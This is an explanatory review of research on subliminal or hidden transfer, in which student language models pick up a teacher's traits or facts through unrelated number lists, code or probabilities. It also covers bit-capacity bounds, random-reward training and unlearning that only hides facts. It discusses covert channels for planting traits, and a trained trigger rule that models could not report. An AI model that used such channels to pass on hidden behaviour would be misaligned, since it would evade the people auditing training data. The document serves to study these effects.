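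Most students in hidden-transfer experiments train only a LoRA. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much LoRAs can store in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* In a small test model, LoRAs stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a LoRA on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per weight, while one of nearly the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53. This fits the earlier finding that models hardly learn new facts when only their attention layers train. But attention layers can store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models without any feed-forward layers reached nearly two bits per weight after 1,000 exposures.

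A body of facts contains far more information than a preference. Choosing one favourite from 100 animals takes less than seven bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the birth date alone takes 16 bits, because there are 67,200 possible dates. Adding the birthplace, university, subject and employer brings the total to about 47. Lack of room in the student is not the main obstacle, since Tan and colleagues stored about 2.3 million bits in a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B, enough for tens of thousands of such biographies. But they trained directly on the material, whereas a student in hidden transfer has to get the facts from outputs about something else.

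### A toy calculation

A single linear layer shows why this is harder for a fact than for a constant shift. Suppose the layer takes in 1,000 numbers, and the teacher differs from the base model by one new association. Its weights are

$$W_T = W_0 + v k^\top$$

where $k$ is a random key of length one and $v$ is the value. For an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by $v\,(k \cdot x)$. If the input is the key itself, the difference is exactly $v$.

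Now suppose that all the transfer data lies within 50 of the 1,000 directions. The student starts from $W_0$ and trains by plain gradient descent until it matches the teacher's outputs on all this data. Each training example changes the weights by an error multiplied by $x^\top$, so the student's weights can change only in the 50 directions that the data contains. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses the same property to express any linear layer trained this way in terms of its training inputs. If $P$ is the projection onto the 50 directions, the student ends up with

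$$W_S = W_0 + v\,(Pk)^\top$$

It now agrees perfectly with the teacher on the transfer data. When someone asks about the fact, the input is $k$, and the student's output differs from the base model's by

$$v\,(Pk \cdot k) = v\,\lVert Pk \rVert^2$$

The squares of the 1,000 coordinates of $k$ add up to one, and a random key is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of the 50 coordinates that survive the projection therefore add up to 50/1,000 on average, so the student recovers on average 5% of the association's strength. For a particular key, the figure is usually between 3% and 7%. It can never be negative, which is consistent with the gradient theorem.

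A student that acquires five per cent of the teacher's association has usually acquired too little to change its answer. If the teacher's association adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, it multiplies the odds of that answer by about 22,000. The student's version adds 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

A constant shift, by contrast, can transfer completely. Suppose every input to the layer, whether from a number list or a question about animals, has the same component along some direction $u$. The teacher can then add a constant shift by changing its weights by $v u^\top$. Since $u$ is one of the 50 directions in the transfer data, $Pu = u$, and the student recovers the full shift. Questions about animals also contain $u$, so the shift affects those answers too.

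With many facts, the associations also interfere. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analyse memories that are sums of such terms, $\sum_j v_j k_j^\top$, and separate what the layer retrieves into a signal and cross-talk from the other facts. In the toy student, the response to the key of fact $i$ is

$$v_i\,\lVert Pk_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot Pk_i)$$

In the student, the signal is about 5%, and each of the other facts typically contributes about 0.7%, with a random sign. In the teacher, these figures are 100% and about 3%. The right value therefore still stands out among the new facts in the student, but all of them are weak compared with what the base model already tends to output.

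### What would change the result

The choice of 50 directions is arbitrary, and the recovered share rises in proportion to the number covered. If the transfer data covered 500 directions, the student would recover half of the association, and if it covered all 1,000, the student would recover all of it. Broad data should therefore pass on facts better than narrow data, which is consistent with the digit classifier's success with random noise. Number lists may well be narrow, but the calculation does not measure how narrow they are in a real model.

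Real keys are not random either. The key for an invented physical constant may overlap with the representations of number lists, since both involve digits. If half of the key's squared length lay within the transfer data's directions, the student would recover half of the association. But overlap between the keys of different facts increases cross-talk, so the student might give one compound's melting point for another. Garcia and colleagues' formulas include a penalty for overlapping keys.

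Nonlinearity can help or hinder transfer. In Geva and colleagues' formula, a key that doesn't match the input has no effect on the output. If the fact's key stays inactive on every number list, the teacher's outputs contain no trace of its value, and the student can't recover it. But training a network with several layers also changes the representations its later layers receive, so a student can learn things that a single linear layer could not, as the digit classifier did.

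The calculation also assumes that the student is trained on the layer's exact outputs, whereas a language-model student gets only tokens sampled after many more layers of computation. Most students train with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately and so can push the changes outside the 50 directions. That would change the student's response to $k$, but not necessarily towards $v$.

### When one vector looks like knowledge

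Some fine-tuning that seems to teach facts works much like a constant shift. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw conclusions from information scattered across their training data. In one task, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities. The model could then name the city, for example Tokyo, and answer other questions about it. In another, they fine-tuned the model on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and it could then describe the function in words or code, for example as $3x + 2$.

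Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at different tokens. The additions nearly always lay along one direction, even when the model processed an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a single vector from scratch in place of the LoRA, and it performed as well as the LoRA or better on the tasks about cities, functions and attitudes to risk. This seems to undermine the distinction between dispositions and facts, because a single vector can encode a city's identity as well as a preference for owls.

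The researchers' explanation is that the base model already represents the concept, and the vector steers towards it. Gemma's weights encoded a great deal about Tokyo before the experiment and lacked only the connection between Tokyo and the codename. For the city and function tasks, the researchers added their trained vector only at the codename's tokens. In the terms of the toy calculation, they supplied the key by hand, and the vector had to hold only the value. They also extracted vectors from the function LoRA and added them at every position, which worked less reliably. It worked at all because the questions involved only one codename, so the vector did not have to distinguish it from others.

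Suppose the model also had to learn that "City 67890" means Lagos. Adding both vectors at every position would push the model towards the same mixture of Tokyo and Lagos for either codename. To keep them apart, the model has to produce a different vector for each name, which requires a matrix such as $v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top$. Each further independent association generally adds one to the matrix's rank, until the rank reaches the width of the layer. Methods for inserting many facts at once therefore change weights instead of adding a vector. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), a successor to Meng and colleagues' method can edit up to 10,000 facts.

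A constant vector can sometimes produce different behaviour for different inputs, because the rest of the network is not linear. Wang and colleagues trained one to make Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Although they always added the vector at the last token, the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, whose representation happens to favour risk. If so, the network's existing attention mechanism detects the trigger. Neither this model nor one trained with a LoRA could report having such a rule. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning: one trained vector recovered a substantial part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. In both cases the vector could rely on abilities the model already had.

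In principle, a vector could encode thousands of facts in its exact values, with the rest of the network decoding them. Trained models seem poorly equipped to do this. Tan and colleagues trained 190 vectors that they placed before the input like extra words, and these stored 0.19 bits per number, a sixteenth of what a LoRA of the same size could store. Each vector therefore held about 36 bits, less than the 47 bits in one invented biography. The model was very small, and the longer vectors of a larger model could hold more. Still, the result suggests that one vector can hold a link between a codename and a city, or perhaps a short password, but far less than the contents of a chemistry handbook.

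## How much information number sequences and code can carry

A teacher that writes 10,000 lists of ten numbers, each between 0 and 999, can encode up to about a million bits, because each number can take 1,000 values and so holds up to $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. That would be enough for 1,500 different constants of 200 digits each.

Most of those bits are noise, because the lists differ from one another mainly through random sampling. A copy of the base model without the teacher's trait would write very similar lists, so a student can learn about the teacher only from differences between what the two models tend to write.

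In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tested whether transfer depends on how much information the numbers can hold. They restricted Qwen2.5-7B teachers that had a favorite animal to two-digit numbers, and then to single digits, which hold at most 3.3 bits each. Transfer got stronger for every animal except the panda, although they had expected it to weaken. They tentatively suggest that a smaller set of numbers concentrates the signal in fewer distinct tokens.

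### A bound on what the data reveal

Suppose researchers choose a secret $s$ at random from a list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or all 200-digit numbers, and build it into a teacher. Let $P_s$ be the probability distribution of that teacher's transfer data, $\bar P$ the average of these distributions over all possible secrets, and $Q$ the distribution of the data that the base model would write. The number of bits that the data $D$ reveal about the secret $S$, on average, is the mutual information:

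$$I(S;D) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\|\, \bar P)\big]$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2. Writing out the logarithms gives an identity that brings in the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\|\, Q)\big] = I(S;D) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, Q)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so

$$I(S;D) \le \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\|\, Q)\big]$$

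The data therefore reveal at most the expected divergence between the teacher's outputs and the base model's. Two standard results, both stated in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026), make this bound usable. The chain rule splits the divergence into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_s(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big]$$

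Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token after the same text. Because of the data-processing inequality, neither filtering the teacher's replies nor training the student on them can add information about the secret, so the student cannot end up with more bits about the secret than the replies contained.

Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 bits per number, and the 10,000 lists contain 100,000 numbers of one token each. The data then reveal at most 1,000 bits, a thousandth of their raw capacity. A 200-digit constant, like the one the LessWrong reader proposed, contains $200 \log_2 10 \approx 664$ bits, so it would fit within this limit. At 0.005 bits per number, the limit would be 500 bits, and no training method could reliably teach a student the whole constant.

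### Measured divergences

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls and had it write number lists. They then measured how well the same model predicted those lists under various system prompts. The expected loss with the teacher's own prompt is the entropy of the teacher's outputs, meaning their unavoidable randomness, and any other prompt adds the KL divergence between the output distributions under the two prompts. The loss averaged 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, which gives an estimated KL divergence of 0.106.

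These losses are presumably averages per token in natural-log units (nats), since the loss for a whole list would be far higher. The difference of 0.106 nats is about 0.15 bits, 15 times the illustrative figure. Over 100,000 tokens, that comes to about 15,000 bits, and the lists contain more tokens than that, counting separators.

Very little of this divergence can be information about the animal, since a choice among 100 animals carries less than seven bits. Much of the divergence may not be specific to the preference. In one of their searches, Hu, Koyejo and Potts looked for any string of tokens that lowered the loss, and found gibberish prompts that closed about 60% of the gap. With those prompts, the model named the animal in only 9% of its answers, compared with 98% with the teacher's prompt.

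The signal is also spread unevenly across tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much the likelihood of each token in a list differed between owl-loving and neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences, in either direction, accounted for 67% of the list's total. This fits the earlier finding that students learn mainly from divergence tokens.

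Hu, Koyejo and Potts also prove that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, no other system prompt fits a teacher's lists as well as the one that produced them. The argument would also apply to a prompt containing a 200-digit constant. But the more similar the lists two prompts produce, the more data it takes to tell the prompts apart, and two prompts that differ in a single digit may produce almost identical lists.

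### Why a student may learn less than the data reveal

The bound limits how much information any method could extract from the data. Gradient descent on a student's weights is one such method, and it can miss information that other methods would extract.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts demonstrate this directly with SALVE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt, asks the model to put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the number lists. The resulting prompt named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs, even with some datasets from which ordinary students learned no preference. Some of those datasets did transfer the preference when the researchers added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. SALVE's prompts closed about three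 quarters of the gap in loss, so they recovered the gist of the teacher's instruction but not its exact wording. That is enough to identify a preference, but not a constant, which has to be recovered exactly.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard for gradient descent. They gave the teacher a known steering vector $\Delta_T$ for an animal and trained only a vector, $\Delta_S$, in the student, so that they could compare the two directly. They trained one student on the teacher's sampled tokens and another on its full probabilities, using the same number lists for both.

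At the first training step, the two students moved in almost exactly the same direction, and neither direction was close to $\Delta_T$. They diverged with more steps. The student with full probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while the student with sampled tokens was still far from it even with tens of thousands.

For small vectors, the direction in which the student with sampled tokens moves is approximately

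$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \bar\xi$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly a small change in each direction affects the model's probabilities on number lists. The term $\bar\xi$ is the error from training on one sampled token at each position, and it disappears when training uses the full probabilities instead.

The student learns quickly in directions that strongly affect the number lists and slowly in the others. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of one such direction, $\delta$ the size of the teacher's vector along it, and $\eta$ the size of each training step. After $k$ steps, the student has recovered

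$$\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\big]\,\delta$$

plus an error whose variance rises towards $1/(N\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of training tokens.

Suppose two directions have $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, and the teacher's vector has size 0.1 along both. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student recovers 90% of the first component after 22 steps and 90% of the second after about 2,300. With 10,000 tokens, the typical error eventually reaches 0.01 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, where it is as large as the signal. The student would need 100 times as much data to reduce the error in the second direction to 0.01.

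The same example shows how data can satisfy the bound and still teach a student very little. For small changes, each direction adds about $\tfrac12 N\lambda\delta^2$ nats to the divergence, which is 50 nats for the first direction and half a nat for the second. Nearly all of the 50.5 nats therefore concern the first direction, and the student barely learns a fact that depends on the second. If $\lambda$ is zero, as it was for the directions that the data never touched in the single-layer toy calculation, the student can't learn such a fact from any amount of data.

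More training on the same lists eventually increases the student's error. With 500 lists, the error of Chen and colleagues' student was lowest after 100 steps, and by step 1,000 it was 2.8 times that of a student that had learned nothing. Each time they doubled the number of lists, the best stopping point moved later, to 190, 330, 560 and 880 steps. New replies to the same 500 requests helped as much as replies to new requests, so the benefit came mainly from more draws from the teacher's probabilities. This would explain why repeating 10,000 lists forty times helped Feng and colleagues' students less than adding new lists did.

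In this deliberately simple experiment, the student trains one vector, which has only 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, so a few hundred lists with full probabilities are enough to determine them. A body of facts stored across many weight matrices has far more components, and the coverage of the data could become the limit again. Chen and colleagues leave students trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning to future work. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that precision improves with data in LoRA students too. Larger datasets often sharpened a student's coarse preference towards the teacher's exact one.

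### Code

A program usually has many more tokens than a list of ten numbers, but many of them leave little choice. If the teacher and the base model both give a closing bracket a probability of 99.9%, the bracket reveals nothing about the teacher. Free choices, such as variable names, can reveal something. Suppose the base model is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", while the teacher picks "total" 55% of the time. That choice contributes

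$$0.55\log_2\frac{0.55}{0.5} + 0.45\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.5} \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}$$

With ten such choices in each of 10,000 programs, the limit is about 720 bits. In this made-up example, the long programs carry slightly less information than the short number lists in the earlier illustration. Real programs could carry more, because a programmer also chooses comments, layout and the order of operations.

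Cloud and colleagues showed that preferences pass through code, but transferring a preference requires only a few bits. In the nearest comparison with another structured medium, Van der Weijden and colleagues had teachers continue real chess openings in standard notation, and preferences transferred more weakly than through numbers. The weaker transfer probably isn't due to the rules of chess leaving less freedom, because the models rarely produced fully legal continuations and the filter checked only the notation. The single-digit lists also transferred preferences better than the three-digit lists, even though single digits left less freedom.

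### Full probabilities

The bound applies to sampled text but not to logit distillation, where the student is trained directly on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.400 and the teacher gives it 0.404. With samples alone, it takes about 15,000 of them for the typical sampling error to shrink to the size of that difference. A student trained on the probabilities gets the difference from a single example, limited only by numerical precision. This is why the students that Behrens and Zdeborová trained could recover memorized associations.

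*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) varied the number of auxiliary outputs that the student had to match in a version of the digit classifier with 512 hidden units. The student's accuracy on digits levelled off at about 92.6% once there were roughly half as many auxiliary outputs as hidden units. Language models have 6 to 32 times as many vocabulary tokens as hidden units, so the number of outputs may not limit transfer between them. The paper presents this as a cautious extrapolation because it did not test a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

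In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer between small language models can also work with much less data. The student models wrote continuations of ordinary text and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for those continuations. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

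Part of that advantage comes from a less hidden signal. The researchers removed animal references from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still included the word "bear". When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer of a preference for bears fell sharply, though not to zero. An implanted fact, such as an invented constant, could leak the same way if the teacher gave the constant's digits slightly too much probability in unrelated text.

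### Copying only the number frequencies

Number lists can carry a signal through the choice of numbers, their order, or how they depend on the request. Tang and colleagues isolated the choice of numbers. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, to prefer an animal, had it write 10,000 replies, and counted how often each number came first. They then took lists from the original model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so the frequencies were the only information from the fine-tuned model in the new lists.

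Students trained on the teacher's own lists gave "dog" an average probability of 0.730 on questions about favourite animals. The average was 0.459 for students trained on the synthetic lists and 0.011 for those trained on the original model's lists, so the frequencies alone preserved 62% of the transfer. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, they preserved 40% to 92%. In four versions of OLMo-1B, another open model, they preserved only 5% to 36% for elephants.

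Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers shuffled the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

A frequency table for 1,000 numbers contains far less than a million bits of information. With 10,000 draws, a number that should appear ten times will typically appear between seven and thirteen times, so a student gets only a rough estimate of even this table. In Pythia, that estimate was often enough to pass on most of a preference.

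These percentages are hard to compare with earlier results because the teachers' replies were unusually short. The teachers had been trained to stop after naming an animal, and they also stopped early when writing numbers. At the end of pre-training, the five teachers in the main comparison averaged 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per reply, while the synthetic lists had about ten. When Tang and colleagues cut the synthetic lists for dogs to one number, the share of transfer the lists preserved fell from 62% to 29%. For twelve other teachers that wrote longer replies, the full synthetic lists preserved only 11% of the transfer.

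This may explain part of the conflict with Cloud and colleagues, who found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. If a reply has only one number, there is no order to shuffle. But the strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number per reply, and the frequencies of their numbers carried much less. Most of their signal was probably in how the number depended on the request.

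The early stopping also shows that a teacher can diverge from the base model without revealing much about its preferred animal. The original Pythia model ended only 3.9% of its replies before the length limit, while the typical dog teacher ended 99.5%. This difference counts in full towards the bound, but a teacher trained to prefer cats would stop early too, so the student can learn almost nothing about the animal from it. In the identity above, it belongs to the term $\mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, Q)$, the part of the divergence that all the possible teachers share.

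### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They wrote 19,990 requests for more numbers and used a standard Python function to fill the replies with uniformly random numbers, which contain no information about any animal.

They first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all the lists. For each number, they used gradients to estimate how much training on it pushed the model towards naming an elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly against that answer out of the loss. Those numbers stayed in the copy's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

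| Training | Share of answers naming the elephant |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 10% of numbers left out, chosen against elephants | 50% |
| 27% left out, chosen against elephants | 80% |
| 50% left out, chosen against elephants | 92% |
| Numbers left out at random | 18–21% |

Leaving out the numbers that favoured elephants instead reduced the elephant's share to almost nothing. The method also raised cats from 2% to 54% and wolves from 4% to 45%, but snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%. The effect did not depend on just a few numbers. When Long and Paulo divided the numbers into ten groups by their estimated influence and left out one group at a time, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% to 50%. The most effective numbers differed even between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds.

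All the information about elephants came from the choice of which numbers to leave out. With up to 200,000 numbers, that choice could in principle encode more than 100,000 bits. But someone who already had the model, the lists and the method could reproduce the choice exactly knowing only which of the 17 tested animals was the target, which is about four bits of information. Llama's weights already contained the rest of what the student needed, including what an elephant is and how to name one.

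Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and do not know why the method works so well. Their method also differs from ordinary hidden transfer because the selection used the desired answer directly. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of a tiny amount of information causing a large change in behaviour.

### What a list of facts would need

A preference needs only a handful of bits, and every list in the dataset can repeat them, whereas a set of facts needs different bits for each fact. At 47 bits per person, 1,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies contain 47,000 bits. If all of the 0.15 bits per token measured for Qwen concerned the biographies, the dataset would need at least 310,000 tokens to carry them. At the illustrative rate of 0.01 bits per token, it would need 4.7 million. Feng and colleagues trained students on 500,000 lists, which contain several million tokens,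 so an ordinary experiment could use datasets of these sizes.

The amount of information that number lists can carry therefore does not rule out the transfer of facts. A harder requirement is that each fact must change the lists in its own way, by enough for the student to distinguish it from sampling error and from other facts. The measured 0.15 bits cannot show whether this happens, because the measurement compares a teacher instructed to love an animal with a model given no such instruction. A better test would compare two teachers whose implanted constants differ in one digit. If their number lists were practically identical, a student could not learn that digit from them, however much both teachers differed from the base model.

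## Reviving knowledge the student already has versus teaching it something new

A model that already has an ability in its weights can improve a great deal after training on a signal with no information about the task. Research outside hidden transfer has demonstrated this for both skills and facts. So if a student gets better at mathematics after training on a teacher's number lists, the improvement does not by itself show that the lists contained something about mathematics.

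### Training on coin tosses

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards by coin toss instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and gained 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

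Before this training, the Qwen model already wrote a short Python program in 65% of its answers and predicted the program's output, although it could not run code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, more often than its answers in plain language. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. The researchers also got much of the improvement without any training, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." That raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

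Random rewards probably strengthen a model's existing habits because of a clipping rule in the training method, GRPO. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so random rewards push an answer's probability up as often as down. Under the clipping rule, training stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.9, downward pushes stop at 0.72, but upward pushes are never clipped because the upper limit, 1.08, is above 1. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

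### A stored method or stored answers

The Qwen model's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems from a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

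Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards did not. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis. Part of the original gain only made up for a loss caused by the chat template, the standard formatting around a conversation. The model did much better without the template, and training largely brought it back up to that level.

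Other researchers dispute both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that stronger models gain because fewer of their wrong answers receive a reward by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

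For hidden transfer, it matters little whether the model had stored a method or the answers. Either way, the coin tosses contained no mathematics.

### The same training, different gains

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too. The researchers used two saved versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from after training on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned them random rewards. They then trained both versions on both sets, 16 times each.

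| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The two versions in each pair of rows trained on exactly the same answers and rewards, so the difference in their gains must come from their weights.

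The average gains were far smaller than the best ones, which may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found no reliable improvement. Random rewards contain no information about the right answers, but the best runs still benefited from some, because picking the best of 16 runs by testing them provides at most four bits.

Another experiment resembles hidden transfer more closely. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, a version of OLMo rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, it never got above 23%. A model can therefore get better at mathematics by training on nonsense, as long as something in the prompt calls up the right behaviour. In a hidden-transfer experiment, the control student should receive the same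 requests as the real one, in case the requests alone call up the behaviour being tested.

A low score doesn't show how much a model has stored. Two OLMo versions both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% at best and the other 55%.

### Facts that come back

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget chosen material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the material was gone. They applied three such methods to sets of facts that a model had learned in pre-training, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth.

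The facts were chosen to be independent, so knowing when one organization was founded, for example, does not reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had removed the facts from the weights, retraining on some of them should not have restored the others. But accuracy on the others returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Most of the facts were still in the weights, and the model had only stopped using them.

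Deeb and Roger also found that the kind of training that revived suppressed facts did almost nothing for facts the model had never learned, which supports this reading. They made up random birthdays for invented people and retrained a model on some of them. The model had seen none of the birthdays before, and on those left out of the retraining it scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

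When they first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Facts from fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from pre-training, though this was only one dataset. Low recovery also doesn't prove that a fact is gone. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal means

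$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

If a student's weights hold no information about an answer, they would be the same, apart from chance, had the answer been different, so no training on unrelated material could bring the answer back. A failed attempt to recover a fact cannot establish that the weights hold no information about it, because another method might succeed.

These results make hidden transfer harder to interpret. A student trained on number lists might start answering dozens of factual questions correctly, even though the lists contained none of the answers. If its base model had already learned those facts, a general push towards answering that kind of question could be enough to produce the improvement.

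### Counting the bits

Reviving an ability should take less information than teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by limiting how many weights can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is hardly enough for a new skill. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) similarly found that a rank-1 LoRA recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trainable weights.

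Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Before a model trains on an example, its probability for the correct answer $y_i$ determines how many bits someone would need to encode that answer with the model's help:

$$\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) = -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of one eighth costs three. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how much more each of the $n$ training answers cost than a new answer costs the finished model, on average:

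$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Suppose two models train on 1,000 examples of a task, and each model's loss falls from 3 bits per answer to 0.5. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after ten examples, so its EDL is 10 × 2.5 = 25 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily throughout training, averaging 1.25 bits above its final value, so its EDL is 1,000 × 1.25 = 1,250 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already and the second probably had to learn it.

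If the training answers are chosen by coin toss, nothing the model learns from them helps it predict new ones, and the expected EDL is zero. A model that must also learn a format, such as starting with "The answer is", will improve quickly at first for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens in the answer itself.

In their experiments, LoRAs began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the ability was latent, and at more than 1 bit when it was new. They do not yet have a theory to explain these thresholds. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several families of models, reports that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out a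 latent ability.

### Classifying a hidden-transfer result

EDL cannot be applied directly to the teacher's number lists that a student trains on, because it assumes that the training and test examples come from the same task. On the lists, it would measure how well the student learned to predict the teacher's numbers. But EDL can still help interpret a result, such as a rise in the student's accuracy on some other task from 20% to 60% after training on the lists.

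1. Train a control student on lists from the base model, with the same requests. If the control also reaches 60%, the improvement does not depend on anything the teacher knew.
2. If the control stays at 20%, train a fresh copy of the base model directly on the task until it reaches 60%, and calculate the EDL. This estimates how much information the base model needed.
3. If the answer is a few dozen bits, the lists may only have activated an ability that the student already had. If it is many thousands, revival becomes a much less likely explanation.
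4. Train the student directly on the task as well, to a level above 60%, and compare its EDL with that of a base model trained to the same level. If the student needs fewer bits, the lists gave it a head start.

The last step could also detect partial transfer in a student whose answers had not improved, much as further training revealed a difference between the two OLMo versions that both scored 3.5%.

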